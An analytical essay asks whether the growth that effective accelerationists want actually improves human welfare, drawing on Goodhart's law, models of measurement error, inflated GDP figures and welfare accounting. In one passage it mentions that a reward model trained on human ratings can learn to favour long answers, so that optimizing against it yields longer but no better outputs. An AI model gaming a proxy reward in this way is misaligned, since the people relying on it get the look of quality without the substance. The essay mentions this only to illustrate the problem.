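# Does techno-capital growth track human welfare?

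## What effective accelerationists want to grow, and what they say it does for people

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a loose movement of engineers, founders and investors who want technological and economic growth to go faster, above all in artificial intelligence (AI). According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, an anonymous Twitter account named Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022, to applause, criticism and puzzlement. In late 2023, *Forbes* identified the man behind the account as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded Extropic, which designs chips for AI. The movement's name is a reply to effective altruism, whose members try to work out from first principles how to do the most good. Many of them think advanced AI could lead to human extinction.

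Effective accelerationists describe markets and technology as a single process that feeds on itself, which they call techno-capital, a term taken from the philosopher Nick Land. Better tools bring cheaper goods and new profits, and the profits pay for still better tools. They advise removing obstacles to this process, beginning with most regulation of AI. Whether that is good advice for people in general depends on what the growth does for them, which the movement's two best-known texts describe quite differently.

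### Output, energy and compute

Effective accelerationists repeatedly call for increasing three quantities. The first is output, the goods and services an economy produces. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services produced over a period. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) mostly means output when he writes of growth, and he expects it to come from technology that makes more with less. The second quantity is energy. Andreessen wants everyone in the world to use as much as people in rich countries use now, and then a thousand times as much.

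Verdon prefers to measure growth by energy rather than economic output. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, from December 2023, he rejects GDP as a measure because the value of a currency changes, and claims that energy is much harder to game. He uses the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations logarithmically by the power they use. A Type I civilization uses as much power as reaches Earth in sunlight, a Type II civilization uses the whole output of the Sun, and a Type III civilization uses that of a galaxy.

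Andreessen and Verdon include compute, or computing power, in what they call "intelligence". Compute is the part of machine intelligence that can be counted. Andreessen wants to put intelligence and energy in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity". In a 2026 interview, Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, Verdon roughly defined a civilization's total intelligence, which he calls "the ultimate good", as the watts it uses multiplied by the intelligence it gets from each watt. His company works on increasing the intelligence per watt.

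These quantities can grow at different rates. For example, a more efficient chip yields more compute from the same energy. Andreessen hopes to see as many prices as possible fall to practically zero, but a good that sells for nothing adds almost nothing to GDP, so GDP would leave out some of the success he hopes for.

An earlier e/acc blog post, which Fridman read aloud to Verdon on the Lex Fridman Podcast, lists increasing human flourishing as one of four goals for civilization, to be pursued through policies that favor population growth and economic growth. The other three are to harness more energy, to create artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of the mental work people do), and to develop transport to other planets and stars.

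### Growth as a means

Andreessen values growth for what it brings. "We believe everything good is downstream of growth," he writes, and he says the techno-capital machine "works for us". He explains how with textbook economics. Buyers and sellers trade only when both gain. Technology lets firms produce more from fewer inputs, so prices fall, which helps buyers as a raise would. People spend the savings on new things, which creates jobs making them. He adds that higher productivity pushes wages up and that inventors keep only a small share of the value they create. As evidence, he cites the Green Revolution as an answer to starvation, indoor heating as an answer to cold, and vaccines as an answer to pandemics.

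This is a claim about cause and effect, so evidence can count against it. Suppose a country doubled its output and energy use over thirty years while its people became no healthier, happier or freer, and nobody could find a war or an epidemic that had hidden the benefit. Andreessen would have to concede that growth had not brought the benefits he claims for it, at least in that country.

But he also holds that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology created. A believer can therefore respond to every bad result by calling for more growth and more patience, and without a deadline, that response is compatible with any data. Specifying that a particular harm will be gone within a set number of years would make the claim testable again, and for some problems it would have passed the test.

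Andreessen also does not say whether he wants to raise total human welfare or the welfare of each person. He would like a population of 50 billion or more, which can raise the total while leaving each person no better off. Still, the text consistently presents people as the beneficiaries of growth.

### Growth as the end

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Verdon and bayeslord, 2022) starts from physics but draws conclusions that go beyond it. Bayeslord is another anonymous account, whose owner founded the movement with Verdon. The paper's argument is roughly as follows.

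1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to take on forms that capture more of it and give it off as heat. This is the physicist Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation. The universe therefore favors futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy available to do work.
2. Life is matter of this kind. Evolution and intelligence are further ways of finding energy and using it to survive and replicate.
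3. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, because it moves resources to whatever maintains and enlarges civilization.
4. People should therefore help the process along.

The fourth step does not follow from the other three. Those are claims about which futures are likely, and a likely future can be bad. A commenter on the post gave the example of a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but refuses, on the grounds that the universe wills her nutrients to return to the soil.

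Verdon usually replies, as he did on the Lex Fridman Podcast, that thermodynamics is like gravity, and people have to obey it whether or not they believe in it. If that were his whole argument, there would be no need for a movement to help thermodynamics along. In the Manifold interview he adds that people have a reason to join in, because those who decline to accelerate will lose out to those who do. This prudential argument works on people who already care whether they or their descendants survive, so it relies on the human interests that the physics was supposed to replace.

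E/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" toward larger and smarter civilizations that find free energy and convert it to "utility". Verdon and bayeslord use that word for whatever helps a civilization sustain itself and grow, while economists use it for what people want or enjoy. They also write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and Verdon counts himself among the movement's post-humanists.

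No finding about human health or happiness can refute a goal like this, because a machine civilization that captured half the Sun's output after the last human had died would count as a success. One can dispute the physics or reject the value, but welfare statistics can only show how much pursuing the goal would harm people.

Some of this language is for show. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes a boast from Verdon's account about building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us", and Verdon told Fridman that the movement deliberately wrapped its ideas in jokes, partly to grow unnoticed. He and bayeslord also present their text as quickly assembled notes, so any single phrase is weak evidence of what they believe. But Verdon has since defended the substance at length, most recently in 2026.

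### Two answers from the same man

Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that his side and the effective altruists both want to "ensure humanity flourishes" and differ only in their loss function, a machine-learning term for the quantity an optimizer minimizes. Earlier in the conversation, he said the world will converge on whatever configuration of matter or information grows the most, and that people can join in or go back to the forest.

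In the 2026 interview on Manifold, Verdon again argues from both physics and human welfare. He calls the capture of free energy a much better metric of progress than pleasure and pain, and says that suffering, from the standpoint of physics, is "not even an objective thing". A few minutes later he opposes control of AI because it would cause a lot of suffering and oppression, and he promises that an accelerating world will have very long lives and a very high quality of life. His host, the physicist Steve Hsu, asks whether e/accs want to increase the energy a civilization controls, which is what a visiting alien would measure, and calls this quite a different goal from "ape happiness". Verdon agrees, "totally", and then says that this need not mean leaving human brains behind.

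Verdon joins the two by arguing that pleasure and pain are the body's noisy estimate of its chances of lasting. He thinks it makes more sense to measure persistence itself, and living things persist by capturing energy. He may be right about why pain evolved. But if flourishing simply means lasting and growing, the claim that humanity will flourish is no longer a claim about how people's lives go. Verdon also doesn't insist that humans be the ones who last. He lists several paths: people stay as they are and die out, change their genes quickly, or merge with machines, while purely synthetic minds go their own way. He expects all of these paths to be explored and says he is at peace with that.

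Effective accelerationists can answer the objection that growth might hurt people by saying that thermodynamics doesn't depend on whether people are hurt, and can answer the complaint that this view is cold by pointing to cured diseases. The two replies are consistent as long as growth helps people, but they conflict when it doesn't, which is the case under dispute. Rudolf and Florence, two writers on the Effective Altruism Forum who accept that growth and energy get too little attention, call parts of the movement's deeper ideology "incoherent and inhuman". "Incoherent" describes this pair of replies well, but "inhuman" fits only the claim that growth is the ultimate goal, which many people who use the e/acc label probably never held.

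Verdon's position on the objective changed little between 2023 and 2026, though he now emphasizes persistence more, under the influence of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In 2023 he compared AI to wolves that people bred into dogs, but on Manifold he wants to align human culture with the persistence of machines as well as machines with human wishes. He says that his views on control have moved from pure decentralization to a balance, and that he can conceive of some regulation of AI later but wants none for now. He had already told Fridman that the best point lies somewhere in the middle, so this change is smaller than it sounds.

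### Welfare on three accounts

If growth is a means to welfare, it matters what welfare is. Welfare is how well people's lives go for them, and philosophers have three main accounts of it. Hedonists say it is pleasure and the absence of suffering. Preference theorists say it is getting what one wants. Others list goods such as health, knowledge, friendship, freedom and achievement, and say that a life with more of them goes better even for a person who does not much want or enjoy them.

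The three accounts differ on Verdon's favorite bad example, wireheading, which is the direct stimulation of the brain's sense of reward. He extends the word to drugs, slot machines and endless scrolling. Suppose a man pays each month for a device that keeps him in mild bliss on his sofa. He renews every time, though whenever he thinks it over he wishes he had never started. On the hedonist's account, his life goes well. The preference theorist has to decide whether to count the preference he acts on or the one he has on reflection. On the list account, his life goes badly even if he has no regrets. GDP rises by the price of the subscription whichever account is right.

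Andreessen never chooses among these accounts. He defends markets as a preference theorist would, by appealing to willing exchange. Yet he also praises eudaimonia, the Greek idea of flourishing through excellence, and says that a universal basic income would turn people into farmed zoo animals. He names Nietzsche's "Last Man", the comfortable creature who believes he has discovered happiness, as an enemy. If firms sold the bliss device to a hundred million willing buyers, the result would be an enormous gain by his argument for markets but a disaster by his criticism of the Last Man.

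Verdon is clearer, since he rejects hedonism outright. He attributes hedonism to effective altruists, though he admits he is unsure they all hold it. He objected to the man on the sofa by telling Fridman that feeling good in the short term leads to decay and death "because you're not being productive".

In poor places the accounts seldom conflict, because clean water, enough food and a child's survival past infancy are gains on any of them. They conflict more often at higher incomes, where more of what people buy resembles the device. The choice of account also affects which evidence counts. Hedonists can use surveys of mood and list theorists can use life expectancy, while economists who ask what people would pay for something are measuring preferences. The common survey question about satisfaction with one's life as a whole doesn't fit neatly into either of the first two accounts, because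 it asks for a judgment and people's moods affect the answer.

### What "tracks" can mean

Someone who says that growth tracks welfare may be making any of three claims.

1. In past data, places and times with more output or energy have also had higher welfare.
2. Growth caused the gains, so more of it would bring more welfare, other things being equal.
3. The two would still agree if people made growth the target and pushed it far beyond its present range.

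Rudolf and Florence have good evidence for the first claim. In their data, life satisfaction has a correlation of 0.79 with GDP per head and 0.74 with energy use per head, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Both figures use logarithmic scales, so each doubling of income is associated with the same increase in satisfaction, whatever the starting point. Among the 142 countries they plot, every country with high average satisfaction also has high GDP and energy use per head.

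Even correlations that strong leave the second claim open. Competent government might raise both incomes and satisfaction, or healthy and contented people might simply produce more. Income and energy use also rise together so closely that comparing countries cannot show which one matters. Rudolf and Florence point out that trends in human well-being look flat, erratic or very slow before the industrial revolution, and that the variables with good long records rise sharply after it. The timing makes it hard to believe that growth had no part in this. But they add that people were lucky, because industrialization happened to make a nation's power depend on a large, educated and prosperous middle class. If growth improves welfare through that dependence, it will do so only as long as the dependence lasts.

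Accelerationists need the third claim. A thousandfold increase in energy use is about ten doublings beyond today's rich countries, and no country has data from that range. Growth may also work differently there. In the loop that Rudolf and Florence describe for the past few centuries, people had ideas, ideas made wealth, wealth bought food, and food supported more people. In the loop they expect from advanced AI, wealth buys energy, energy runs AIs, the AIs have ideas, and those ideas make wealth. This second loop can run without feeding anyone. They write that it could go on benefiting humans for a very long time, provided it does not decouple from the human economy. Data from the 142 countries cannot show whether it will decouple, because every one of those economies has needed human workers and customers.

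## How a measure fails once it becomes the target

No country has data from the range that accelerationists are aiming for, but economists have long known that statistical relations often break down when people try to use them for control. They call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, he wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for control purposes. The blog post *Goodhart's Law, or duck-shoving* (2025) notes that this was an aside in a paper about a practical problem. Officials had relied on a fairly stable relation between interest rates, incomes and the amount of money people held, and hoped to use it to control the money supply. Then the Bank lifted its ceilings on lending in 1971, banks competed for deposits, and the money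 supply grew much faster than the old equations implied.

Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the law concerns real regularities that depend heavily on the institutions of the time. The correlations that Rudolf and Florence report could likewise be real and still end once economies stop needing people.

Most people know the law in a later form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this version and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it. Taken literally, it is too strong, since a hospital that sets a target for handwashing may well end up with cleaner hands. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways the relation between a measure and a goal can break. In its model, a regulator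 cannot observe the goal and therefore accepts only those states of the world in which a measurable proxy for the goal clears a threshold. This selection alone can cause regressional and extremal failures. Causal failures come from the regulator's own interventions, and adversarial failures come from other people with their own goals.

### Lucky errors and long extrapolations

Regressional failure is the mildest of the four. Anyone who selects for a high score also selects for errors that raised it. Suppose an adviser, looking for the best growth policy, copies the country with the highest reported growth. That country probably did grow fast, but errors probably also raised its figure, because countries that grew just as fast but had errors that lowered their figures are further down the list.

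These errors can be large. *Why Is Growth in Developing Countries So Hard to Measure?* (2021) lists reasons for them in poorer countries, including too few statistical staff, outdated methods, large farm and informal sectors, and scarce price data. *Discrepancies*, a study of why growth figures differ, describes databases that disagree about the same country, sometimes because one still holds a forecast after an official estimate has come out. Growth would be an imperfect measure of welfare even if it were measured without error, so the winner's growth is also likely to have done less for its people than growth of that size usually does.

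*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, calls this the easiest form of the problem to beat and says to "just use Bayes", which here means marking down high scores according to how unreliable they are. Manheim and Garrabrant say nobody can avoid it. Both are right, because marking down corrects the adviser's forecast but doesn't always change his choice. If he marks every country down by the same fraction, the ranking stays the same and he copies the same country as before. He chooses better only if he knows which countries' figures are less reliable.

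Extremal failure happens when a measure moves outside the range in which anyone observed its relation to the goal. In one version, the relation was only an approximation, like a straight line drawn through a short stretch of a curve. Suppose each doubling of energy use per head goes with half a point more on a life-satisfaction scale from 0 to 10. That might fit today's countries well, but over the ten doublings in Andreessen's thousandfold increase, a country now at 7 would rise to 12 out of 10. The line has to bend somewhere, and today's data don't show where, or whether it then flattens or turns down. Lives may keep improving beyond what the scale can record, but then the surveys are no evidence about those lives.

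In the other version, the process behind the relation changes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, which varies with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer. Someone who had learned the relation near the ground perfectly would still be wrong about wind speeds above that layer. The AI-run economy that Rudolf and Florence foresee could similarly change the process that links growth to welfare. *Embedded Agency* treats extremal failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure because the change is sharp.

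### Raising GDP without raising welfare

Causal failure happens when somebody raises the measure by a route that doesn't pass through the goal. National accounts offer two standard examples.

Two neighbors who each look after their own small child agree to swap, each paying the other $20,000 a year. If both declare the income, GDP rises by $40,000, but the children get the same hours of care, probably from someone who loves them a little less. A parent who pays a nursery usually takes a job, which produces something new. But GDP also counts the nursery's fee, which pays for care that GDP left out when the parent did it unpaid, so it still overstates the gain.

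The second example is a storm that destroys a thousand roofs. Statisticians count the repairs as output but don't subtract the lost roofs from GDP. If the roofers would otherwise have been idle, GDP rises, even though the town ends the year with only as many roofs as it had at the start. If they would otherwise have been building houses, GDP may not rise, and the town goes without those houses.

These two examples matter when a government makes growth its target and looks for the easiest way to raise it, though neither shows that most growth is an illusion. Richer countries pay for more of their care, and their people live longer, so a careless reader of the figures might recommend moving care into the market to raise growth. AI developers can make the same mistake. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how a model trained to predict human ratings might learn to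 reward long answers, because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting answers by the model's scores would then produce longer answers that are no better.

A regulator who understands a relationship correctly can also disrupt it by acting on it. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine someone who uses a good model of wind speeds to choose a site for windmills, and then builds so many that they slow the wind.

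### Governments that inflate the figures

Adversarial failure requires people who know about the measure and want something else. The social scientist Donald Campbell similarly observed that the more heavily people rely on a statistic to make decisions, the more others will try to corrupt it. Manheim and Garrabrant repeat a story, which they treat as possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and some people responded by breeding cobras. Growth figures are an obvious thing to corrupt because the governments that produce them also depend on them to stay in power.

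Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, tested whether autocracies exaggerate their growth by comparing official GDP with the light that satellites record at night. Homes, shops and factories give off more light as an economy grows, and governments can't alter the satellite data. If autocracies exaggerate, the same increase in light should go with a larger increase in reported GDP there than in democracies. The data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, graded for freedom by Freedom House, according to a summary under the same title from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent, so that true growth of 2 percent is reported as 2.7 percent.

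An earlier draft, Martinez's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2018), sets out the method. He regressed the logarithm of GDP on the logarithm of light, a score for autocracy, and the product of the last two. The key coefficient, on the product, measures how much more GDP growth an autocracy reports for the same growth in light. He also controlled for anything constant about each country and anything that affected all countries in a given year. The method assumes that, without manipulation, a country's form of government would not change how its light translates into GDP.

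That assumption could be wrong. Autocracies might have different industries or bring electricity to their villages at a different pace, and the relation between light and output also varies with the period and the satellite. Martinez checked for differences in industry, urbanization, access to electricity and statistical capacity, and none of them explained the result. His stronger evidence is when and where the gap appears. It is larger in years of low growth and before elections. It appears in investment and government spending, for which statisticians rely on the government's own information, but not in private consumption, exports and imports, which outsiders can partly check. Differences in street lighting are unlikely to produce that pattern. The size of the effect is less certain. The draft, which covered fewer countries and years, put the inflation factor for the most autocratic regimes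 between 1.15 and 1.3.

The correction also changes which countries seem to have grown fastest. In the draft's raw data, Freedom House classed only 4 of the 20 fastest-growing countries between 1992 and 2008 as free. After the correction, 9 of the top 20 were free, and China's economy grew to slightly less than two and a half times its initial size instead of more than tripling. The adviser who copies the country with the highest reported growth can therefore be misled by luck and by the inflated figures that some of the top countries report.

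Democratic governments may overstate growth too. In a working paper that also uses night lights, the economist Ho Fai Chan and co-authors found that, in democracies, overstating growth by about 1 percent went with a 0.5 percent rise in the number of people intending to vote for the incumbent.

An accelerationist who wants real growth still needs some way to distinguish it from fake figures. Night lights work as a check partly because no government gains by faking them. If ministers' careers depended on the amount of light seen from space, they would keep lights on just to raise the measurement.

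### The goal plus an error

How much damage an imperfect measure does depends on the kind of error in it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the simplest possible model:

M = G + ξ

M is the measure, G is the goal, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the error, whatever makes the two differ. For growth, each option could be a policy, a technology or a company. G is its effect on people's welfare, and M is what it adds to output, in the same units.

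Suppose that G and ξ are independent and that each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of zero. Call the variance of G σ² and the variance of ξ τ². Then the average value of the goal among options that score m is

E[G | M = m] = m·σ²/(σ² + τ²)

The fraction is the covariance of the goal G and the measure M, σ², divided by the variance of M, σ² + τ². This is the slope of the best-fitting line for predicting G from M. When the variables are normal, the average of G at each value of M lies exactly on that line.

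If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so an option that scores 4 has a true value of 2 on average. An option that scores 2 has a true value of only 1 on average, so choosing the higher score still helps. It continues to help as selection gets stricter. If both variances are 1, the best-scoring of ten random options scores about 2.2 on average and has a true value of about 1.1, while the best-scoring of a thousand scores about 4.6 and has a true value of about 2.3. The true value and the amount by which the score overstates it both roughly double.

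In the normal case, the correlation between M and G falls toward zero among the options near the top, because their scores are nearly the same and explain little of the remaining differences between them. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" Goodhart because the goal still keeps rising. They also allow the goal and the error to be correlated, with covariance c, which changes the fraction to (σ² + c)/(σ² + τ² + 2c). This is negative only when c is below −σ², and in that case high scores would have gone with low welfare in the ordinary data too. So if the distributions are normal, a measure that works in the middle of the range also works at its ends. If growth and welfare were like that, growth's good record would be nearly all the evidence an accelerationist needed.

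### Errors with a thick tail

Normally distributed errors do so little harm because they are almost never huge. Other distributions have thicker tails, so extreme values are more common. Under a power law, each time the size of an error doubles, errors at least that large become rarer by the same factor. If that factor is about six, errors at least eight times the usual size are about two hundred times rarer than errors of at least the usual size, whereas a normal error eight standard deviations out practically never occurs.

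El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyze a case where the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the measure's error is independent of the goal and follows a power law. As selection on the measure becomes stricter, the average goal value among those selected first rises, then falls sharply, and eventually returns to about one half, the average that random selection would give. While the average is falling, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

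For example, suppose errors follow a power law with the factor of about six, and we accept only options that score at least 10. A worthless option, with G = 0, needs an error of at least 10 to be accepted, while the best possible option, with G = 1, needs an error of at least 9. Errors above any high threshold average about 1.67 times that threshold. The accepted worthless options therefore have average errors of about 16.7 and average scores of about 16.7, while the accepted best options have average errors of about 15 and average scores of about 16. Worse options need larger errors to be accepted, and those that are accepted exceed the minimum score by more on average.

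When the threshold is very high, an error large enough to push one option over it would have pushed nearly any other over too, so the score gives almost no information about the goal. The average value of the goal therefore falls back to what random choice would give, but no lower. If the error is exponential, with a thinner tail than a power law's, the average rises to a plateau and stays there.

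El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when the error has a thick tail. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9 over all options, picking a group smaller than the top 49 percent can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14 percent, and picking the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. For the correlation of 0.79 between GDP and life satisfaction, the same formula gives a limit of 78 percent, so one could safely rule out only the bottom 22 percent. That figure is only an illustration, since the 0.79 compares countries rather than policies and nobody has shown that the error has a thick tail. The limit is also too strict in some cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot an example in which both goal and error follow power laws and selection does no harm until one picks about the top one in four million.

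An accelerationist can use that last case. If the goal has the thicker tail, the very top scores come mostly from real value, and the measure becomes a better guide to the goal the harder people optimize for it. The history of technology gives this some support. Vaccines and the Green Revolution, two of Andreessen's examples, did far more good than a typical invention. If a few gains of that size account for most of what growth does for people, chasing the largest gains in output might be quite a good way to find them.

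In the cases so far, the worst result has been wasted effort. Selection can push welfare below what random choice would give only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this can happen even when the error has the same variance and an average of zero at every value of the goal, as long as its tails are thickest for the most harmful options. As selection gets stricter, the highest scores come increasingly from those options, and the average value of the goal falls without limit. For growth, the danger is that the ways of making output enormous might disproportionately be ways that hurt people.

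They also simulate a service that recommends content to a user and measures success by the user's estimated satisfaction. The measure underestimates how much people come to want what they have already seen. Across 100,000 versions of the service, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, close to the figure for GDP and life satisfaction. The version that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best available version would have scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about real systems. But companies in a real economy also sell people things that change what they want.

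### Telling the cases apart

A weak correlation between growth and welfare among the fastest-growing countries would prove little, because the correlation weakens at the top even when selecting for output does no harm. A more informative test would sort policies, products or regions by how much they added to output, then compare the average gain in welfare in the top tenth, hundredth and thousandth. If the average keeps rising from group to group, selecting harder for output still improves welfare. If it levels off, selecting harder adds nothing, and if it falls, selecting harder does harm.

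Finding the shape of the error's tail takes a great many cases. A set of 142 countries is too small to show the most extreme thousandth, and in the middle of the range a thick-tailed error can look much like a normal one. Companies, products and local policies are numerous enough to show the tail. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the frequency of power-law errors falls along a straight line at large sizes, while that of normal errors falls ever more steeply. It also matters whether the options with the largest errors did nothing for people or hurt them, since the errors can push the average below the random level only if large errors tend to go with harm.

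All of this requires some knowledge of the goal, G, but Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that in practice people can observe neither G nor the error. They suggest combining several measures of the same goal. This helps most when the measures go wrong for different reasons. For welfare, they could include child mortality, life expectancy and satisfaction surveys, preferably gathered by people whose jobs don't depend on the results.

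Even a thorough study of past growth could miss an extremal failure, because a power law fitted to the errors of the past two centuries may not hold for a thousandfold increase. To judge that case, we need to know why growth has helped people so far and whether those reasons would still apply.

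## How closely output and welfare have moved together

Growth has mostly helped people through what they can buy, what they earn and what their governments can afford.

Someone who would have paid $50 for a lamp but gets it for $20 is $30 better off. Economists call this difference consumer surplus. Suppose a cheaper way of making lamps spreads through the industry, and competition pushes the price down to $5. The same buyer now gains $45. If she still wants only one lamp, she spends $15 less, so the lamp trade shrinks in dollar terms even though she benefits more. Andreessen relies on this mutual gain from trade, which doesn't require anyone to plan it or wish her well.

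An employer who gets more from each hour of work can pay more for it, and has to if rivals would otherwise hire the workers away. *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*, a defense of the manifesto, quotes Gizmodo writer Ropek dismissing it as "bad libertarian economics". Over the long run, Andreessen's case on wages is stronger than Ropek's, because countries where workers produce little never pay most of them well. How soon and how fully pay follows productivity depends on how badly employers need workers.

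Growth can also raise welfare through taxes, if the government is competent. A government that takes 30 percent of national income has ten times as much to spend on each citizen if the country becomes ten times richer per person. It can't buy ten times as many lessons, since teachers' pay rises along with everyone else's, but it can buy about ten times as many vaccines and water pipes, which cost roughly the same everywhere.

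### How much innovators keep

Andreessen writes in his manifesto that the creators of a technology capture "about 2% of the economic value" it creates, and the rest goes to society. AI for Less Suffering, a site that grades claims about AI, marks the manifesto down partly because he cites no source for the figure.

In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, the economist William Nordhaus (2005) estimated the extra profits that American firms earn by innovating. A firm that cuts its costs keeps the whole gain if it leaves its price unchanged, and passes the whole gain to its customers if it lowers its price by the same amount. Nordhaus estimated that firms at first keep around 7 percent of the gain from new technology, and he judged that this share shrinks by about a fifth each year as rivals catch up. On these estimates, firms keep about 2.2 percent of the gain over the long run.

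Nordhaus estimates how a gain is split between firms and their customers, assuming there is one. By his method, a machine that makes cigarettes cheaper to produce would look as good for customers as one that does the same for spectacles, because most of the savings go to the buyers in both cases. He also leaves out people who are neither buyers nor sellers, such as workers who lose their jobs to the machine and neighbors who breathe its smoke. His figure is an average over half a century of American business, in which rivals could usually copy a good idea within a few years. A company whose rivals couldn't afford to catch up might keep much more of the gain.

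Andreessen can fairly use the 2 percent figure to answer people who think inventors keep most of the benefits of technology, but the figure doesn't show that 98 percent of a new technology's effects are good for people.

### Putting a value on free chatbots

Generative AI is a good test of how much GDP misses, because most people who use chatbots pay nothing for them. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that Americans got $97 billion of consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024, while OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google took in about $7 billion from it in the United States. Their estimate appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* and is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). In a set of slides, Collis calculates the surplus by multiplying 82.3 million users by $98 a month for 12 months. On these figures, users got about 93 percent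 of the combined surplus and revenue. The blog post *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) puts the $97 billion at about a third of one percent of American GDP and calls that somewhat low.

The estimate has since grown. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked each of about 1,900 users whether they would give up all generative AI tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted each sum, they estimated that the average user would want $124.50 a month in March 2026, up from $98 in July 2025. For 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion for July 2026, though the increase came from new users and the average value per user fell slightly after March.

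About one user in eight accounts for nearly half of the $124.50 average. Half of the users in March 2026 would have given up the tools for about $11, but 12 percent refused even $500, and counting each of them at $500 contributes about $60 to the average. The true average could be higher, since some of those people might have refused $5,000. It could also be lower, since the payments were hypothetical and people often name larger sums when no money changes hands.

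GDP probably does understate what chatbots do for their users, which supports the accelerationists' case. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their study is not a full welfare analysis, because it leaves out side effects such as digital addiction and loss of expertise. They also measure preferences, which can differ from welfare. The man on the sofa, for example, would ask a very high price to give up his bliss device for a month.

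### Measuring welfare in units of consumption

Consumer surplus from one product doesn't measure how well people live overall. Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, tried to combine several things people care about into one number. They imagine a person who will live a whole life in some country but doesn't know whether he will be rich or poor, overworked or idle, or how long he will live. They then ask how far his consumption in the United States would have to fall before life there was no better to him than life in, say, France. If it would have to fall to 92 percent of the American level, they count French welfare as 92 percent of American welfare.

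In the simplest version of their model, the answer for a country is λ (the Greek letter lambda), where

log λ = u·(e − e\*)/e\* + (log c − log c\*) + (v − v\*) − ½(σ² − σ\*²)

Asterisks mark the values for the United States. Life expectancy is e, average consumption is c, the value of leisure is v, and σ² is the variance of log consumption, which measures inequality. Inequality lowers a country's welfare because an extra dollar helps a rich person less than a poor one, so Rawls loses more from the risk of being poor than he gains from the chance of being rich. The average value of a year of life in the country is u, so extra years add more to welfare where life is good. To set the scale of u, Jones and Klenow assume that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth $6 million, in line with studies of how much money people demand to accept small risks of death.

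In 2005, France had 67 percent of American GDP per person and 60 percent of American consumption. But the French lived longer than Americans (a life expectancy of 80 compared with 77), worked less (535 hours per person a year compared with 877), and shared their consumption more equally. Longer life, leisure and equality each add roughly ten points, which brings French welfare to 92 percent of the American level.

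Across the 13 countries for which Jones and Klenow had detailed household surveys, the logarithms of GDP per person and of welfare have a correlation of 0.98, but the median gap between the two measures is about 35 percent. Incomes in the sample differ by a factor of more than 64, so a gap of that size barely lowers the correlation. With rougher data for 152 countries in 2007, the correlation is 0.96, and some of the gaps are much larger.

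| Country | GDP per person (US = 100) | Welfare (US = 100) | Life expectancy | Consumption as share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100.0 | 100.0 | 77.8 | 85% |
| France | 70.3 | 91.5 | 80.8 | 78% |
| Japan | 71.3 | 82.8 | 82.5 | 72% |
| Norway | 112.8 | 81.0 | 80.4 | 46% |
| Singapore | 117.1 | 56.7 | 80.4 | 43% |
| Botswana | 25.1 | 4.3 | 52.1 | 48% |

Singapore got rich partly by working long hours and investing heavily, and its people consumed less than half of what they produced. Investment allows more consumption later, so some of Singapore's welfare shortfall reflects delayed consumption. So does some of Norway's, since Norway saves much of its oil income for the future. Botswana's shortfall comes largely from AIDS, which had cut life expectancy to 52, along with extreme inequality and low consumption.

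Among the nine economies in Jones and Klenow's table of selected countries with at least 70 percent of American income, income and welfare have a correlation of about −0.3. The countries were hand-picked, so this is not an estimate for rich countries in general. But it shows that the 0.98 correlation comes mostly from the gap between rich and poor countries, while accelerationists usually want to start from countries that are already rich.

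The correlation also comes partly from how the two are measured. Consumption is most of GDP in most countries and the largest part of the welfare measure, so the two would be correlated even if money did nothing for anyone's health or happiness. Jones and Klenow found that differences in lifespan, leisure and equality don't cancel the differences in consumption, and in poorer countries they usually add to them.

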